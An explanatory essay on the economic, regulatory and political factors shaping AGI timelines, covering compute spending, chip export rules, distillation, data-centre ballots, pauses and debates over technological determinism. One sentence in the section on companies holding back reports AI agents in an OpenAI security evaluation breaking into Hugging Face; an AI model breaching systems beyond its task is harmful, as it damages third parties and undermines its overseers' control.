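Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI, Latitude Media reports. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, according to a Xinhua report from November. The spending has bought a lot of chips, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

The best measurement of what the chips contribute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and used a regression to divide differences in test scores among training compute, techniques the whole field shares, and the advantages of particular companies. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The top model's training compute grew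 about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared algorithmic progress was worth only another 7.5-fold. Counting just these two, compute's share on a logarithmic scale is

ln 5,000 / (ln 5,000 + ln 7.5) ≈ 81%.

Compute explained only 32% of the differences among all 809 models. A developer willing to stay behind the frontier can therefore save a lot of money through ingenuity.

The 80–90% figure may already be out of date, because it describes a period when the main way to improve a model was to make it bigger. The latest frontier model in the comparison is GPT-4.5, which scores below o1 and o3 on the index that Kaplan used, despite better pretraining. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of training text, which probably misses much of the compute that developers now use for reinforcement learning.

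On the other hand, compute may account for some of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small model one at a time to find the source of that gain. Together, the innovations they tested improved the model's efficiency less than tenfold. The biggest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and it grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. These experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

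If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a halt in investment would slow progress more than the first section's calculation suggested. In that calculation, effective compute took about 4.6 years to grow a thousandfold. If yearly algorithmic gains fell from threefold to 1.5-fold because companies could no longer try new methods at larger scales, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, and the same increase would take 8.5 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability eventually stops rising once compute does, however good the algorithms become. But this is far from settled. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates almost tenfold.

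### From slower spending to later dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what a slowdown in spending would do to dates. They use METR's time horizons for AI tasks and assume that algorithmic research depends on experiments, which need chips. Since compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, their model makes the two growth rates proportional:

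future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

For example, suppose the horizon is 5 hours and doubles every seven months. It reaches 160 hours, about a month's work, after five doublings, or 35 months. If compute growth instead drops from fourfold to twofold a year, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale halves, so each doubling of the horizon takes 14 months and reaching 160 hours takes 70 months.

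Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI would have reached that milestone later even without the slowdown, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

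These are the largest delays attributed to money in any published model here, and they depend heavily on the assumption about experiments. That assumption excludes a takeoff driven by software alone, so the delays would be shorter if AI automated research, as in *AI 2027*. Whitfill and colleagues checked one of the model's predictions on two families of open models and found a roughly constant relationship between compute and time horizon, with some levelling off at the top, but they don't consider this decisive.

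Later evidence fits the model less well. The doubling time of time horizons has since halved, which under the model would require compute to grow at twice the rate. Yet METR did not attribute Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in training compute. Progress can evidently speed up without extra money, but it might not continue if spending were cut sharply.

### The chip rule of November 2026

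The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed that. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Jensen Huang says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, so a company could run small projects under the threshold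 but not train a flagship model.

The rule blocks several workarounds. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule by spreading a large job over several buildings. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also needed when someone else uses remote access to train a model for a Chinese company. But the agency will consider applications case by case, and some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). The rule had therefore barely begun to work by early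 December.

The clearest estimate of its effect concerns Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might slip to around mid-2027 (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, so a mid-2027 release of K4 would be about six months late. This is an insider's forecast for a complete cut-off, and the six-month interval comes from only three releases.

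To move its work, Moonshot has looked for more computing power in Europe, where the same rule applies to American chips, and it plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, some of whom have been building systems with Huawei. Comparing the two groups in 2027 would be a way to measure the rule's effect. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down while the others keep their pace, the rule is a likely cause, but if they all slow down, something else may be responsible.

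Chinese developers adapted to the earlier controls better than this forecast might suggest. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had made to comply with American rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) connects the controls with a turn towards efficient software and models that anyone can download. The shortage of chips caused more trouble in serving customers. Moonshot admitted in 2025 that Kimi K2 was painfully slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Because Moonshot had published the model, companies with more chips could run it instead. The new rule threatens training more directly than the earlier controls did.

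Even a very effective rule might not delay the world's first AGI, because it slows followers while the American companies at the frontier keep their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Bloomberg has reported surplus computing capacity in Asia since the crackdown. Other customers could rent that capacity. In a roadmap where competition speeds up the leader, a weaker rival might cause the leader to slow down. No one seems to have measured that effect.

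### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The chip rule arrived while American companies were making it harder to train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

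Zhipu's delay of its GLM-5.5 model is the best evidence that blocking distillation slows a developer. The company had planned to release the model in November, and one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The chip rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported this, so it can't explain much of the delay up to then. The same person thought the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, and says its new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters match others three or four times as large.

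Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed by VOA, expects the two restrictions to affect different stages of training. Distillation helps with post-training, so losing it should delay the smaller updates between flagship models fairly soon. A shortage of chips should delay the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. A late model in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the chip rule, and a late flagship in mid-2027 would be weak evidence about distillation.

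Estimates of the overall effect are rough. Tom's Hardware reports that successful safeguards could widen China's lag behind the frontier from between three and six months to nine. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower country that gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, through distillation, published research or other means. The 81% is a modelling result, not a measurement, and follows largely from the AI Futures Project's judgements about China's lag and catch-up time, which Gan built into the model.

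### Voters and data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Many of the measures are narrow. Several apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects already approved.

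After the election, Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counted a much larger amount, 159 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity in states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause. This figure measures exposure to a pause rather than expected delay, because a pause can't delay a project that already has its permits or that nobody was going to finish.

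Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that pauses on permits would delay about 1 GW of data center capacity nationwide if Texas imposes no new pause, and up to 3 GW if it does. If the pauses last another year, they would delay more than 10 GW, and the country would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177. But most of the delayed capacity would be running by the end of 2030.

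A shortfall of 7 GW in 177 is 4%. If computing capacity still grew 2.6-fold a year, the industry would make up 4% in

ln(177/170) / ln 2.6 ≈ 0.04 years,

or about two weeks. At a slower 50% a year, it would take about five weeks. These figures treat lost electricity as an equal loss of computing power and spread it evenly. A company that had planned its next training run for one Texas site could lose much more.

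Local bans and pauses on data centers cause little delay, according to an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Only 2.3 GW of capacity in the affected areas, spread over three projects, was likely to be late, compared with 38 GW due to open in 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026)). SemiAnalysis found that a pause delays a project only if it covers the site, comes before approval, and outlasts the wait for equipment or for a lawsuit to end. Michigan had 45 pauses, but they covered almost no planned capacity. The audit did not include the permit freeze in Texas, which was the largest uncertainty at the time.

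Other counts look worse for the industry. The research firm Data Center Watch found that at least 75 projects worth over $130 billion were delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune (2026)). For the second quarter, it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition had blocked or delayed (Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026)). These counts don't show how many developers built elsewhere. Sightline Climate expected delays at 30–50% of the large data centres due in 2026, but it also blamed power constraints and equipment shortages (Latitude Media (2026)). SemiAnalysis dismissed similar claims because its own year-end forecasts had changed by less than 5% in six months.

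*AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) quotes Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research, who expects Texas projects with power but no environmental permit to slip by 12 to 18 months. Those with neither would probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or "nowhere". Projects that move to another state still get built, so only the delays and the projects that go nowhere reduce the total.

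American data centre capacity under construction rose 48% between December and June, before the election, according to The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). It might have grown faster without opposition, but Rystad Energy thinks slow building work delays far more capacity than the pauses do. Rystad expects the lasting political change to be in the cost of reserving electricity. From January, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt site. This would discourage speculative projects, many of which might never have opened.

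### When companies and governments hold back

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI paused in September, and Anthropic later delayed pretraining. The lengths of such pauses are easier to establish than their effects, because chips keep arriving while training is paused.

If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it has about 17% more after a six-week pause. A training run that uses all of this computing power then takes less than 14 weeks instead of 16, so the model is about three and a half weeks late rather than six. Staff may also use the pause to plan better experiments. But a late model can't help build its successor until it is finished, so each lost week may slow progress more as AI does more of the research.

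The same accumulation of chips limits how long an international pause can last. In Gan's example, a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.7 months. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to detect cheating and respond. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, both countries have reason to pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. *Plan A* requires a main pause of five years. Gan's figures are illustrative, so they don't show that such a pause would fail, but they suggest that a treaty's effect on AGI timelines depends partly on the cost of monitoring.

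Governments can also ask for restraint without a treaty or a law. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography. heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to limit the research to small teams working closely with the agency. The companies said in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) said this appeared to confirm that the work was continuing. Even if the companies had fully complied, they could have kept training stronger models, because the request covered only one use of them.

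## The dispute over whether social factors deserve equal weight

People who agree on how much chip rules and investment affect AI progress could still disagree about how much weight a roadmap should give these factors. Someone might think that a delay of a few years hardly matters because AGI will come anyway, while someone else might care less about the date than about who builds AGI, what they build and whether they should build it.

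### The case for putting technology first

No institution can produce something that nobody knows how to build. Levin and Maas illustrate this with the atomic bomb in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. They argue that if the government had spent 4% or even 40% on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on. An example from AI research is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on an attempt at something like AGI, with only a primitive idea of what that would involve.

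These examples show that knowledge is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. Engineers have known how to build supersonic airliners since the 1960s, yet no airline has flown one since 2003. A missing discovery can prevent AGI even if investors and governments want it, and in principle they could also block it once engineers know how to build it.

Another argument is that societies do make choices about technology, but competition cancels most of them out. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked at Google DeepMind, made a version of this argument in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and societies adapt to it. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, but Dafoe thought it contained a defensible idea, which he called "military–economic adaptationism". He argued that countries and companies adopt technologies for many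 reasons, but those that reject a powerful one tend to lose wars or customers to those that adopt it. In the long run most of the survivors use it, even if many would have preferred a world without it.

There is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption. *Technological Change and the International System* examines how states adopt new technologies, mostly from abroad, and concludes that leaders do more to speed adoption when competition among states is stronger. In a smaller example from the AI industry, Google, which had held back LaMDA, released a public chatbot a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

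Dafoe didn't think the argument held everywhere. He suggested that determinists and their critics could both be right because they study different scales. Technology seems to drive social change over centuries and across continents, whereas the decisions of particular people stand out over a few years inside one company. The argument also depends on strong competitive pressure. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about two centuries while few foreign powers threatened them, and rearmed soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

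Most AGI roadmaps cover ten or fifteen years and a handful of companies. At that scale, individual choices should have a visible effect, although competition among the companies is intense. Dafoe's argument therefore supports the claim that somebody will build AGI this century more than it supports any particular date or builder. It also makes it harder to leave social factors out, because competition is itself a social condition that varies, and *Plan A* is an attempt to reduce it. If competition decides the outcome, anyone drawing a roadmap has to forecast how strong it will be.

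### Who pays for which path

People who want equal weight for social factors often begin with funding. Several routes to AGI look possible, but nobody can afford to pursue them all at full scale, so someone has to choose. Fletcher and Khan trace such choices at OpenAI in their critical pathway analysis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI researchers may be particularly bad at finding new paradigms compared with other scientists. If so, shared enthusiasm for one approach could leave a better one underfunded for years.

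Nobody knows how far the alternatives to large language models would have got with the same budget, which weakens the argument that investors paid for larger models because they worked. Chinese developers, with different funders, also train large language models, but researchers in both countries read one another's papers, so they didn't reach this design independently.

### Roadmaps that help to make themselves true

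A roadmap can also influence the events it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling about every two years. This prediction, known as Moore's law, held for decades, and sociologists of technology have argued that it did so partly because the industry believed it. A firm that expected its rivals to double on schedule had to plan for the same, so it ordered new chip-printing machines for that date, and the makers of those machines designed them in time. The industry then wrote this shared expectation into the semiconductor roadmap.

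Shared expectations helped firms coordinate their investment, but they couldn't remove a physical obstacle. In the early 2000s the industry's roadmap also projected steeply rising clock speeds, but these levelled off within a few years because the chips ran too hot.

AGI roadmaps may also help bring about what they predict. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this mechanism "sociotechnical fiction". Scientists and companies use technical documents and prototypes to describe a technology that doesn't exist yet, and investors then treat the description as close to fact. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher might attract the money for the chips needed to meet it.

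It is difficult to test whether a forecast is self-fulfilling, because a forecast that is simply accurate also comes true. But some predictions are more likely to be self-fulfilling than others. If enough investors believe that spending will double, it probably will, but their belief doesn't directly affect what the models can do after the money is spent.

Believing that AGI is certain to arrive may also weaken opposition to it, since citizens who believe this have little reason to vote on it. Dotson (2015) connects the sense that a technology is unavoidable with obstacles to democratic control over it. A prediction can also turn out false because people act on it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a 12-minute video from October 2025 in which the American senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe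 out the working class. If voters took the warning seriously and restricted automation, the warning would look wrong.

### From capability to use

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Their premise is that benefits and harms come from using AI, and that a new capability has a long way to go before it changes society:

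1. Researchers improve the models.
2. Companies turn the models into products.
3. People start to use the products.
4. Organisations, jobs and laws change to take advantage of them.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan estimates that the last stage takes decades. When factory owners first bought electric generators, they put them where the steam engine had been and kept the old gears and belts. The large gains came from rearranging the whole factory around electric power, which could be delivered anywhere in the building. This reorganization took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers.

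Narayanan's team also measured AI agents built on models that three companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An accuracy of 70% can describe an agent that always succeeds at 70% of tasks, or one that has a 30% chance of failing at any task. An employer can give the consistent agent the work it is good at. The unpredictable agent would complete a daily task ten days in a row with a probability of only

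0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%.

Software development shows how the slower parts of a job limit the gains. By Narayanan's estimate, writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what customers receive. If AI does the coding ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the job takes

2/3 + (1/3)/10 = 0.7

of its former time, so an engineer becomes about 1.4 times as productive.

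Scott Alexander replied for the *AI 2027* team in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's theses, including slow diffusion and strict "speed limits" on AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor felt he mostly did not address their actual claims. For example, they had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections. Alexander answered that there was no reason evolution would have made humans the best possible forecasters. But their claim was about people with good data and tools, whose abilities grow as the tools improve.

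The two groups made more progress in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Until such systems exist, both groups expect AI to spread fairly gradually. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. But Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the results would not be normal at all. The software example, for instance, assumes that AI leaves two thirds of the job untouched, but strong AGI could by definition do that part too.

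Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with the *AI 2027* team about whether a laboratory could produce strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of development. The *AI 2027* team expects the decisive acceleration to happen inside a company.

Narayanan seems to have become a little more cautious since then. The 2025 guide extended the thesis even to AI that improves itself, while the 2026 keynote defends it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. Narayanan still denies that self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence, because a new medical treatment would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. The keynote also described AI as nowhere near the greatest feats of human creativity in science. That claim is harder to defend because AI has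 settled open problems in mathematics, although these results fit Narayanan's observation that AI does best where a computer can check the answer.

The argument from slow diffusion applies better to jobs than to danger. The journalist Derek Thompson praised the original essay and accepted its view of the labour market, but thought that AI's risks might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that followed the essay. They agree that an attacker needn't wait for any organisation to adapt, so the outcome depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They would still rather strengthen society's defences than stop companies from releasing models, partly because they see no physical bottleneck for AI like enriched uranium. *Plan A*, by contrast, relies on advanced chips being scarce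 and visible enough to serve as one.

Social effects are harder to predict than technical ones, which also gives forecasters a practical reason to write less about them. In 2021 Kokotajlo published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but the social ones were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Forecasters may therefore say little about social factors only because they don't know how those factors will change.

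### Critics who reject the goal

Some critics object to AGI as a goal, regardless of when it might arrive. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) classified definitions of AGI and found that they reflect incompatible values, even when they seem purely technical. For example, a definition based on economically valuable work leaves out unpaid care for children and parents, however much people value it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more democratic ways of deciding what future AI should be like.

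Blili-Hamelin also co-wrote a paper, by more than a dozen researchers, that urges the field to stop treating AGI as its "north-star goal". Three of them explained it to Hendrix (2025) in the interview *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people assume everyone means the same thing by it and wants it. Mitchell, who once worked on assistive technology, thinks aims such as helping people get pushed aside. The three also blame the goal for bad science, in which researchers see that a model works and then reason backwards about why, instead of testing a hypothesis stated beforehand. Blili-Hamelin conceded that many accounts of AGI were surprisingly thoughtful and that these scientific problems exist throughout AI. Giving up the goal might therefore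 reduce the problems but would not eliminate them.

Belsunces Gonçalves is harsher, arguing that "deep hype" places its promises so far ahead that nobody can check them, whereas ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment fairly quickly. Vague promises also survive failure better. Insulin has one definite purpose, so a failure would have been obvious, but a company that promises to transform civilisation can change the details and keep raising money. Such promises appeal to venture capitalists, who back unprofitable companies in the hope of enormous returns. This criticism fits OpenAI's undated promise of a "personal AGI" for everyone, but it fits *AI 2027* badly, because that scenario made month-by-month predictions and its authors have published their mistakes.

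Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns for accountability in AI. They complain that many people take the arrival of superintelligence for granted, so the public debates how to align it rather than what kinds of AI people want. They also object to arguments that multiply a small chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future lives, because this makes any violation of human rights today look negligible. Such violations could also lead to catastrophe, they argue, if they weaken democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against grave threats. AlgorithmWatch instead works on methods for assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights, and investigates matters such as data centres and election misinformation.

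The complaint about inevitability is fair for some of the industry but not all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI may soon design its own successors but adds that this is "not inevitable", and *Plan A* would be pointless if nobody could delay superintelligence. Worry about extinction also doesn't depend on future generations, because a 1% chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The complaint about false precision is stronger, because that 1% would be somebody's judgement rather than a measured frequency.

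A more general reply is that people can disagree about how to define a concept and still use it to refer to something real. Economists dispute how to define poverty, but if incomes, diets and housing all improve, poverty has fallen by almost any definition. Similarly, AI's time horizons, its scores on unfamiliar puzzles and its share of research work have all risen, and none of these measures requires a definition of AGI. This answers the objection that AGI is too vague to discuss, but not the objections of Mitchell and AlgorithmWatch, who are mainly concerned with priorities, because a trend can be real and still be a poor goal.

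### When a clearer roadmap makes politics matter more

Levin and Maas combine the technical and social arguments. They describe a scientific problem as having a "surface area", which is larger when more people can work on separate parts of it at once. While AGI's surface area is small, progress depends on a few people having the right ideas, and extra money achieves little. Once researchers know what the remaining parts are, the field has reached a "runway", and a project the size of the Manhattan Project could finish the work within several years.

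Money and politics matter more when a workable design is likely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that AGI within ten years requires both a workable design and someone willing to pay for it, and that a political decision raises the chance of payment from 50% to 90%. The decision then raises the chance of AGI from 2.5% to 4.5% if the chance of a workable design is 5%, but from 40% to 72% if that chance is 80%.

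Levin and Maas also expect governments' aims to change once it is clearer how to build AGI. While no amount of spending would produce AGI, a government gives up little by cooperating on AI rules. When a convincing roadmap appears, it may realise that its rivals could follow the same one, and start a crash programme before they do. Levin and Maas compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

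Whether that comparison holds depends on how dangerous AGI is. Each number in the invented figures below is the value of an outcome to one country. The dangerous version adds a 50% chance of a catastrophe worth −10 to both countries if either one races.

| This country's choice | Safe AGI, rival holds back | Safe AGI, rival races | Dangerous AGI, rival holds back | Dangerous AGI, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
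| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | −5 |
| Race | 5 | 1 | −2.5 | −4.5 |

If AGI is safe, each country benefits from racing whatever its rival does. If it is dangerous, each benefits from racing only when its rival races too, so a reliable way to confirm that the rival is holding back could keep both out of the race. The inspections in *Plan A* are meant to provide that confirmation. Whether a treaty can work therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is, which is a technical question.

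In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the runway. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and they took this as a sign that nobody knew how to spend more. They proposed six kinds of evidence for judging later whether the field had reached it. The right-hand column shows how these apply to the material from earlier sections.

| Sign of a runway | Position in late 2026 |
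|---|---|
| Researchers can list the sub-problems that remain | Partly: Google DeepMind describes four pathways, but there is no agreed list |
| They know how results depend on computing power, data and time | Partly: performance follows fairly regular curves, which don't show what abilities will appear |
| Progress depends on capital more than on rare talent | Largely: computing power explained most of the performance of frontier models up to early 2025 |
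| Several approaches can proceed in parallel | Yes, though coordinating the work is difficult |
| Experiments give quick results | Often in coding and mathematics, less often in the physical world |
| Companies and governments act as if the goal were close | Companies do, governments less clearly |

Coordination could become a bigger obstacle as AI does more research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that a shortage of research inputs has usually slowed technology more than the difficulty of using them all at once. That could change if automation made AI researchers abundant, because a company might then have more of them than it could usefully employ on one project.

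The last sign has changed most. Levin and Maas calculated that a crash programme with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would cost about $80 billion a year, and thought private companies could not afford it. Four technology companies could together spend $700 billion in 2026, almost nine times as much, although a lot of that pays for serving customers. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, such spending suggests that well-informed people think they know what to buy. They may be mistaken, as DARPA was, but if this is the start of a runway, investors reached it before governments did.

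Technical progress could also make politics matter less. Levin and Maas consider a future in which one discovery suddenly turns existing systems into AGI at almost no cost. Governments would then have no large project to fund, inspect or forbid.

### Four questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

| Question | What probably matters most |
|---|---|
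| When will someone first build AGI? | Technical discoveries and the money to apply them, unless governments enforce a limit |
| What kind of AI will it be? | What works, and what funders and competing companies want |
| How will it affect work and daily life? | Reliability, the law and how quickly organisations change |
| Should anyone build it? | People's values, informed by evidence about the risks |

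Dafoe's argument about competition and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion don't conflict, because building AGI and putting it to use are separate events. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI could accept both.

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about what will limit progress once AI does most AI research. If models inside a company kept improving faster after people had largely stopped contributing, without much new data from outside, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of strong AGI. It would be strong evidence against *AI 2027* if the improvement instead slowed until the models had spent years in real workplaces. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic doesn't settle the disagreement, because people there still direct much of the research.

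People also disagree about whether rivals can restrain themselves for long. Arms-control treaties are the usual precedent, but AI, unlike missiles, earns its owners money, so a limit on it has to withstand commercial pressure as well as military fear. However, a company that can keep selling its existing models during a slowdown, as *Plan A* would allow, gives up less than one that has to shut down.

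Better evidence won't settle who should decide whether to build AGI. Loi and colleagues want parliaments, workplaces and communities to shape AI's future, but most of the roadmaps in this comparison leave the main decisions to researchers, companies or national leaders.
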